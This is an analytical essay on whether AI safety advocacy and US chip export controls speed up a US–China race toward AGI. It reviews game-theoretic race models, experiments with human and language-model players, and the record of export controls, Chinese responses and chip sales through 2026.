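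Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Sputnik as an example of a public demonstration starting a close race. President Eisenhower had given speed low priority in the American satellite programme. After the Soviet launch he revived the delayed Vanguard project, and the United States put up its first satellite four months later.

The researchers use the missile gap to make the opposite point, because the Soviets hid how far behind they were. These cases show how the mechanism might work, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often publicity does harm.

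### How far the assumptions hold

In the basic model, each team chooses its safety level once, so Beijing can't answer American controls with restrictions of its own, and neither side can slow down after seeing the other do so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that coordination over time doesn't arise in a game like this, and find that transparency can help firms stop when they can watch each other. The follower's temptation to cut safety still seems to exist in repeated play, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

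The model also fixes the teams and their capabilities in advance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) criticises race models for this, because real developers have to buy computing power and other inputs. A government that loses access to foreign chips can fund a domestic chip industry. Suppose the controls widen the gap to 0.3 and raise enmity to 0.75. If Chinese chipmakers then bring the gap back to 0.2 and enmity stays at 0.75, the leader's safety falls to 0.27 and the risk rises to 73 per cent, from 60 per cent before the controls. The case for controls is therefore stronger if AGI arrives before China can replace the chips it lost.

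Firms may also delay entering a race so they can learn from their rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*.

The basic model's single finish line is a more serious problem. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, so the loser's carelessness is harmless. If controls increase both the gap and enmity by half, the follower's safety level drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while the leader's stays at 0.4. The calculated risk doesn't change, even though the follower is now half as careful. If every test of a powerful system carries some danger, the controls have increased the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that teams that don't know their own capabilities take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, because each team bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

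A laggard might also use a dangerous technology even with no chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related 2021 result, by Stafford and others, that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The rule about proportions would then not hold when relations are worst, which is also when the ceiling on enmity seemed to make controls likely to help.

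The basic model assumes that everyone knows exactly how likely a given level of precaution is to prevent a disaster, which AI developers don't. Rendall and colleagues point out that experts disagree even about whether anyone would notice a misaligned system before it was in control. A team that underestimates the danger takes fewer precautions, which also makes it faster, so the winner may well be one of the more optimistic teams. Export controls would then do more good if the over-optimistic team were Chinese than if it were American.

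The knowledge needed for safety also takes time to acquire, and the model doesn't account for time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it. The formula therefore omits part of the benefit if controls slow the whole race, and part of the harm if they set off a Chinese crash programme that American companies then try to outpace.

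Finally, a disaster in the model is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity, and the leader always keeps going. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be worse than defeat and find that a leader who fears disaster enough may pause even while the follower races.

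## When rivals race and when they hold back

Safety advocates mostly work by changing what officials believe. A new belief affects the race only if it changes what a government does, and whether it does depends on how the government ranks the possible outcomes.

Game theorists distinguish two main cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a coordination game, each side does better by racing only if the other races. Suppose a campaign convinces Washington that China is racing. This changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because Washington would have raced anyway, but in a coordination game it could start a race that neither country wanted.

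### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and adjusts them one objection at a time. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| Payoffs | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see them | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
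| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

According to the paper, racing stops being the dominant strategy once winning alone is worth only 3. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Only the payoffs in the last row produce a coordination game, so the case against racing depends heavily on how much cooperation is worth.

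According to the paper, little should be read into the numbers beyond their order, but they show how beliefs affect the choice. Let *q* be the probability that the rival races. With the payoffs in the last row, racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*, and holding back is worth 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 5*q*. Holding back is better if *q* is below two-thirds, so a campaign that raised Washington's estimate of *q* from 50 to 70 per cent would lead it to race. With the payoffs in the first row, racing is better at every value of *q*.

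### Whether racing makes the rival race

*Against racing to AGI* also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy and claims that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race.

The matrices support this only in part. With the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, the rival races either way, so restraint gains nothing. With the cooperative payoffs, the rival's best reply is to copy the other country's choice. So the claim holds if cooperation is as valuable as the paper maintains, which supporters of racing doubt. The paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. Copying also requires each country to see what the other is doing, but in the matrices they choose without knowing.

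The claim can also fail in the opposite direction. In a footnote, the paper mentions but does not pursue the possibility that an AI catastrophe would be much worse than a rival's victory. Suppose this makes a two-sided race worth −1, while winning alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. The best reply to a racing rival is then to hold back. This is the game of chicken, in which a country that visibly commits to racing deters its rival from doing the same. American acceleration could therefore provoke China, deter it or make no difference, depending on how Beijing ranks a two-sided race against losing and against mutual restraint.

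### How much danger makes firms hold back

A payoff matrix gives each side a single choice, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop (0) to a maximum (1). Amodei had called that September for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

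In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which that disaster arrives. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does.

The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Two quantities decide which they do:

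- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- If a firm's rival is racing anyway, the firm gains (1 − *g*)α by racing too.

When the hazard is below the smaller quantity, the two firms do better by racing even when considered together, and they won't pace for long. When the hazard is above the larger quantity, a firm prefers to slow down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. When the hazard is between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

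In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard grows with distance above the threshold, and for a racing firm it is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs. Relative to their starting profits, two firms that start level are each worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead is worth only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

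Faster safety progress can rule out permanent racing as an equilibrium. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* to 0.6 does this by lowering the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that lasts after its rival finds out. When the hazard is low, pacing fails even if firms see each other's progress without delay. When the hazard is moderate, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, pacing is possible with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium whenever there is any delay.

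These firms care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would hold back at a lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they don't model governments. They also assume both firms know the hazard. In reality people disagree about it, so advocacy could change officials' estimates.

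### When a state would pause

Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose whether to pause work on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses avoids that risk but falls behind a racing rival. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins, without that risk. So a "moratorium" in this model is closer to slow and careful development than to a lasting ban.

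The states' choices depend on the capability gap and three other quantities. *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which works much like enmity in the 2016 model. At *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. σ is technological uncertainty, and the weaker side wins more often when it is higher. The table follows from the paper's formulas, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

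| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Rivals level | One rival ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

This matters for chip controls because they widen the gap. At a cost of 2, a wider gap makes the leader pause but rules out a mutual pause. The chance of disaster is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if evenly matched rivals race and zero if they both pause. At a cost of 4, the same gap makes a mutual pause the only outcome. Whether controls help therefore depends partly on how much both governments fear losing control. At a cost of 2, it also depends on whether evenly matched rivals would have raced or paused.

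Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers, so it is a rough summary of opinion. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump has since revoked that order, which weakens the evidence about governments. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

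### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a terrible enough catastrophe eventually makes both sides pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players are already racing, and each has to decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but a disaster ruins both, whoever caused it.

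Suppose any deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would mean a loss of *D* for each player, and a safe win is worth 1. A player that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.8 − 0.2*D*, while a player that waits lets its rival deploy and expects −0.2*D*. The difference is 0.8 however large *D* is, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. Even if *D* is 100, deploying first is rational because it gives an expected payoff of −19.2 rather than −20.

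Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows with *D*, because a worse disaster makes deployment more harmful without making anyone less willing to deploy. Tan also expects "warning shots", disasters that don't end humanity, to have little effect, because they don't shrink the prize.

The result holds only if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose instead that a player who waits takes some pressure off its rival, and the rival's extra testing cuts the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. Deploying first is then better only if 0.8 − 0.2*D* exceeds −0.15*D*, or *D* is below 16, so a catastrophe worse than that would deter a player from deploying first.

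This also explains the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues. In their model, a state that pauses sometimes wins anyway, so pausing reduces the chance of disaster. If a racing state were certain to beat a pausing one, the harm from a disaster would cancel out in their model too.

Tan contrasts the result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and a high enough cost of misaligned AI makes mutual restraint stable. If each model is right about its own stage, warnings about catastrophe do more good before a race begins than during one. For a race already under way, Tan recommends sharing the prize through a windfall clause or making developers liable for unsafe deployment, though liability would be no easier to enforce between governments.

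### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* why competing AI companies would hurry. He models three labs during a takeoff, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months. A common rule on how much compute each lab puts into research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent.

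The labs have three reasons to go fast. They prefer earlier rewards, each counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. If racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize before the other two reasons closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent.

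The order of removal matters a great deal. If each lab first has to count the whole danger, the contest explains less of what remains. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk case, which implies shares of under 40 per cent and about 19 per cent when the contest is removed second.

A more basic weakness is that Gan assumes the labs put half their compute into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. At that speed, one more month of delay would cut the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger explain refusing a month only if it would cut the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the contest has to explain the rest. This shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race so fast, but not that real labs care about it that much. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments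 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly. Audits don't slow the race, since a lab that passes them gains as much from going faster as it would without them. If countries behave like these labs, a campaign that slows only the United States would improve safety much less than one that also slows China.

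### When regulation helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn most. Safe developers move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a faster speed, *s*, but lose everything with probability *p*. If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way, and two comparisons determine the outcome.

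- Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than the safe pair if *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1, which means that *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*.
- Copying favours whichever strategy does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safety does better if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they choose unsafe development although all would gain from safety, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development leaves the developers better off and regulation does harm. In a long race, where income earned before the finish matters more, developers can be too cautious at low risks, and policy should then encourage them to take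 more risk.

A 30 per cent chance of disaster looks acceptable in this model because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. The results hold even if a disaster also hurts the other developers. Leaving out harm to everyone else may be reasonable for a product whose failure ruins only its maker, but not for a loss of control over AGI.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom. When a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe development becomes much rarer and regulation is less necessary. Regulators might then influence all developers by targeting the few with many competitors. This is more relevant to companies than to a contest between two countries.

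### Experiments with people and language models

Domingos and Han tested a version of this game on human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game.

Two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and unsafe choices also earn more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each player wins 50 if they tie. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

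The table gives the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the players are in a coordination game, so the better choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. At 60 per cent, being unsafe is better if the rival is more than 32 per cent likely to be unsafe. At 90 per cent, it is better only if the rival is more than 97 per cent likely to be unsafe.

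But the human experiment's preregistered comparison found no clear difference between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions. People may respond less to the size of a risk than the models assume, or the experiment may have missed a real difference. Exploratory analysis linked a player's unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, the player's own first move and whether the player was ahead or behind. This fits the idea that one side's racing provokes the other to race, but exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than a preregistered comparison.

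Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races with two to five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to their rivals and to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models recalled the rules well but failed to track the score or miscalculated expected payoffs. Changing the required answer format could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. These results are therefore poor evidence about how governments would behave.

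Only the winner can suffer a disaster in this game, so the human results can't show whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would deter anyone.

### What advocacy changes in the models

Each kind of advocacy corresponds to a change in one of the quantities above.

| What advocates do | What changes | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of catastrophe | Perceived hazard, or *C*, rises | Favours restraint, except in Tan's model |
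| Warn that the winner will dominate | The perceived prize, or *W*, rises | Favours racing |
| Say that the route to AGI is clear | σ falls | Favours racing between level rivals |
| Say that the rival is racing | *q* rises | Favours racing in a coordination game, changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, favours restraint in chicken |
| Promote verification | Hidden progress falls | Makes pacing possible in more cases |
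| Promote safety research | *g* rises | Favours pacing |
| Promote chip controls | The capability gap widens | Depends on *C* |

Advocates often warn of catastrophe and dominance together, since both follow from the claim that AGI will be immensely powerful. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the net effect of the two warnings depends on the ratio (1 + *C*)/*W*. For level rivals with σ at 0.1, both states race if the ratio is below about 2.6 and both pause if it is above about 9.9. Between those values, either outcome can last.

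Suppose officials in both countries start with *C* at 1.2 and *W* at 0.7. The ratio is 3.1, so a mutual pause is possible. A campaign then convinces them that losing control would be worse than they thought, which raises *C* to 1.5, and that winning would matter more, which raises *W* to 1. The ratio falls to 2.5, and racing becomes the only outcome even though officials are now more afraid of AI. If the campaign had changed only *C*, the ratio would have risen to 3.6 and a pause would still have been possible.

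A message about how near AGI is can have a similar effect. When *W* is 1 and σ is 0.2, rivals who are level in the race both pause if *C* is above about 2.2. If officials become confident about the route to AGI and σ falls to 0.1, *C* has to be above 8.9 for both to pause.

The effect of a warning also depends on which governments it persuades. Suppose a campaign persuades only the US government, so that *C* is 10 for the United States and 1 for China. If the two countries are level, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the United States pauses and China races. China then wins 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. A campaign that persuaded both governments could eliminate the danger.

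### What the models can say about the sign of a race effect

The models can show whether a change encourages or discourages racing in a particular game. They also provide counterexamples to several general claims in this dispute. In Tan's model, a shared danger never deters racing, however large it is. In the game of chicken, American racing discourages Chinese racing instead of provoking it. The argument that warnings about China are harmless because everyone would race anyway holds only in a prisoner's dilemma.

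The models can't show which game the United States and China are playing, or how far a campaign would change what either government believes. When racing and restraint are both equilibria, they also can't predict which one the two countries will settle on. A small campaign could then change the outcome or have no effect, and the models give no probability for either.

This is one reason informed people who agree on the facts about the campaign can defend such different race effects in the running example. Someone who thinks the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma can put the effect of a warning about China close to zero, while someone who thinks they are near the tipping point of a coordination game can put it close to −30.

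The most useful thing to know is whether Beijing would hold back if it were sure that Washington would, but neither the models nor the experiments can show this. If Beijing would, the two countries may be in a coordination game, and reassurance and verification could prevent a race.

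## Whether chip export controls intensify competition

The main chip controls have been in force since October 2022, long enough to show how Beijing responds in practice, which the models can't.

### What the rules restrict

The 2022 rules limited China's access to advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and tools for making advanced chips. The tool rules applied to any factory in China that made logic chips (which do calculations) of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or the more advanced types of memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, and the bureau judged those for foreign-owned factories case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories make chips.

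Officials justified the rules by pointing to China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance of its own citizens. They did not mention AGI or loss of control, so people who defend the controls as safety policy are giving a reason that the government didn't.

Nvidia soon designed chips that fell just inside the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's restricted chips that exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the bureau changed its test to measure a chip's total processing power and its processing power relative to its area, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less processing power but fast memory that helps it run trained models. In 2024 the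 bureau restricted sales of that memory too.

The stated aim had broadened by then. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. A Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to hold China back is reading the policy correctly.

### Trump's sales and Beijing's refusals

The Trump administration has used the controls partly as something to trade. In July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, it dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved exports of the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government.

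The H200 came with more conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a 25 per cent tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and the administration never approved Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

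Beijing then became the bigger obstacle. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several of the largest Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

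The rule of November 2026 is the broadest so far. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers data centres anywhere that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, and it can apply to chips already installed. It also repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited how much computing power most countries could buy. Trump's officials had declined to enforce that rule. Congress may go further with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports.

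### How much the controls slow China

The controls have worked less well than their designers hoped, partly because Chinese firms found other ways to get computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there rented the chips to Chinese companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that this has been illegal since 2023, a position many of the companies involved will not have expected.

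The November rule could considerably reduce China's computing power. If rented chips supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity, as the Institute for Progress estimated, a rule that worked perfectly would remove that quarter and raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power by a third. If the share reached a third before the rule took full effect, the ratio would rise by half. But Beijing could easily offset some of the loss by letting in some of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

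Smuggling also weakens the controls. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Smuggled sales go unreported, so any estimate of China's computing power could be too low.

Chinese firms have also kept buying tools to make their own chips. A House committee found that they bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in a year, according to GuruFocus, an investor news service. The five largest toolmakers' sales to China had risen 66 per cent since 2022, because Dutch and Japanese rules still allowed some sales that American rules forbade. The Congressional Research Service, citing outside experts, reports that Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips at Chinese factories that the bureau knew about but didn't put on its restricted list. High-bandwidth memory is a harder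 problem for Huawei, and some experts consider it a key limit on how many Ascend chips China can produce.

Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. This doesn't show whether the controls have failed, as a critic might say, or kept China from catching up, as a supporter might say, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the demand for rented chips suggests that Chinese companies also think they are short of chips.

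The best guess is that the controls have slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but by less than the rules alone would suggest.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

Supporters of export controls argue that there is less danger when fewer developers have dangerous systems. Silicon Ranch's blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes this case against an essay by Zilan Qian, who thinks it is a mistake to call the controls "AI safety". Silicon Ranch compares chips to nuclear weapons and argues that people can agree that fewer parties should have control without agreeing on which ones.

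The argument holds only if a lack of chips is what keeps a developer from the frontier, the developers who lose access have no good substitute, and the remaining developers are no more reckless than the excluded ones. The last condition gets too little attention. If an American company is the most careless developer, removing its Chinese competitors does nothing about the greatest danger.

The evidence on how careful Chinese developers are is mixed. The Cairo Review reports that some Chinese models lacked safeguards against helping people make biological or nuclear weapons, which American companies such as Anthropic treat as a priority. It also reports that Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's models for such risks and concluded that they weren't dangerous. Missing safeguards matter more as models become more capable, so these results are weak evidence that later models will be safe.

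Silicon Ranch finds no clear safety reason to stop China from building frontier models at their current level. It favors banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Renting is attractive because the provider can later cut off access, whereas a seller can't recall a chip. The US government did almost the opposite in 2026, approving chip sales in the first half of the year and restricting rentals in November.

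### Whether anyone spends the lead on caution

A longer lead makes development safer only if the leading company gives up part of it by slowing down, and its government allows or requires this. So far the American government has shown little sign of doing either, even though American companies are ahead.

Some of the strongest supporters of the controls don't want to use the lead to slow down. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House committee, McGuire calls the controls critical to maintaining American leadership in AI. For someone with that goal, a slowdown would waste the advantage that the controls were meant to secure. Safety advocates may support the same controls but want the opposite result.

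American companies also compete with each other, and chip controls don't widen the leading company's advantage over its American rivals. If its closest competitor is American, slowing down means losing to that competitor, however far behind China is.

A large lead over China could still help indirectly by weakening the objection that any American slowdown would let China win. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown shows that at least one leading company wants one. But in Qian's experience, people in Washington wanted a bigger lead and couldn't say how big, which suggests that the objection doesn't fade as the lead grows.

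A donor should therefore discount the part of a campaign's direct benefit that depends on the leader being more cautious. Suppose that this part accounts for 6 of the 10 units in the running example, and that the other 4 come from keeping chips away from reckless developers. If the chance that anyone uses the lead to be more cautious is only one in four, the direct benefit falls to 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 units. A campaign that also won binding test requirements for American developers would raise that chance and deserve a higher value.

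This premise concerns how much developers spend on safety. The safety case depends more on this spending than on speed, but there is far less evidence about the spending.

### Leverage for an agreement

The controls could also give Beijing a reason to negotiate. The Cairo Review quotes supporters who hope to isolate adversaries until "they are better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", but warns that these supporters will be disappointed.

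The controls can work as leverage on safety only if Beijing badly wants what they withhold, Washington is willing to supply it, and Washington asks for safety measures in return. Washington did make some concessions in 2025, but it traded them for magnets and money rather than safety measures. Some former officials object to any such bargaining because the United States used to refuse to negotiate over security controls.

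Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that older chips aren't worth much to it as a concession, though memory and chipmaking tools may be worth more. China has reportedly pressed Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bills before Congress would have mixed effects on US leverage. A president who can't lift a ban on Blackwell chips can't offer to lift it in return for safety commitments. But Beijing would also have less hope that a friendly president would allow the sale of the chips without such commitments.

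### Hostility and retaliation

Opponents of the controls think they do most of their harm by provoking hostility, and Beijing has retaliated. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which Western manufacturers need, and it has used antitrust law against American chip companies. In September 2025 its market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier antitrust ruling. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs that year, so the chip controls didn't cause all of these measures.

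Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each American restriction pushes China to look for leverage of its own. China's response in November 2026 to the bureau's new rule was a small test of this description. A day after the rule's release, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of abusing export controls, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

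So the dispute didn't escalate that month. But the new suspension lasts only two months, until 27 January 2027, compared with a year for the previous one, so Beijing could bring the ban back soon. It may only have been waiting to see whether Trump would reverse the rule. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping them.

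### Chinese chipmaking

China's drive for self-reliance in chips began before the 2022 export controls, though the controls could have sped it up. In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a policy of leading the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. American restrictions also began before 2022, with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei.

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls clearly strengthened China's push to make its own chips. This is plausible. A Chinese company that could freely buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, so the controls gave Huawei customers. The 66 per cent rise in tool purchases also fits, but some of it may be stockpiling by firms that expected tighter rules.

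Controls on advanced AI chips are a poor explanation for Chinese state funding for chipmaking, which Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts at more than $150 billion. That money helped build capacity in older types of chip.

Nvidia and its allies concluded that America should sell China more chips so that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips. The H200 sales are evidence against this idea, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. China might have protected its chipmakers even without export controls, or three years of controls might have taught it not to rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting the controls can't undo the effect. Either way, a donor shouldn't assume that a campaign to repeal the controls would reverse any harm they did.

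A stronger Chinese chip industry would eventually offset some of the controls' effect on speed. It could also bring in more developers if China exported chips to countries that can't buy American ones.

### Separate economies and Taiwan

Separation has gone further in some parts of the chip trade than in others. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 to expect no revenue from China, while the Dutch toolmaker ASML expected about 20 per cent of its revenue that year to come from there. ASML's share should fall too if Congress passes the Match Act, which would restrict allied countries' sales of chipmaking tools. Countries that trade less have less to lose from a confrontation, and their engineers know less about each other's work, so separation could increase hostility and secrecy.

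The worst outcome would be a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and many other advanced chips. The Cairo Review argues that a belief that American companies were close to AGI with chips from Taiwan could lead Beijing to act against the island. The controls increase this risk because they let only one side get the chips.

This argument depends on Beijing believing that the first country with AGI would dominate, and there is little public sign that it believes this. If Chinese leaders came to believe it, the danger could grow quickly. Their best way to slow the Americans might then be to cut off the supply of chips, which a blockade would do without attacking data centres in the United States. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the controls change the chance of war. Even a small increase could outweigh the other effects, and this risk probably explains much of the gap between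 the people who put the race effect at −30 and everyone else.

### Whether controls and cooperation are compatible

The Cairo Review's own account of international work on AI safety undercuts its complaint that American policy has held that work up. The article praises the process that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 for making much progress over 18 months, during which Washington tightened chip export controls more than once.

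Trump and Xi's 2026 summits are also evidence against the complaint. The first two produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times, and the third produced a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account.

These forms of cooperation require fairly little of either side, though. A hotline doesn't reduce anyone's computing power. An agreement to limit development would need inspections, which are harder to agree on when governments distrust each other. The controls could be compatible with everything signed so far and still prevent the limits on development that safety advocates most want.

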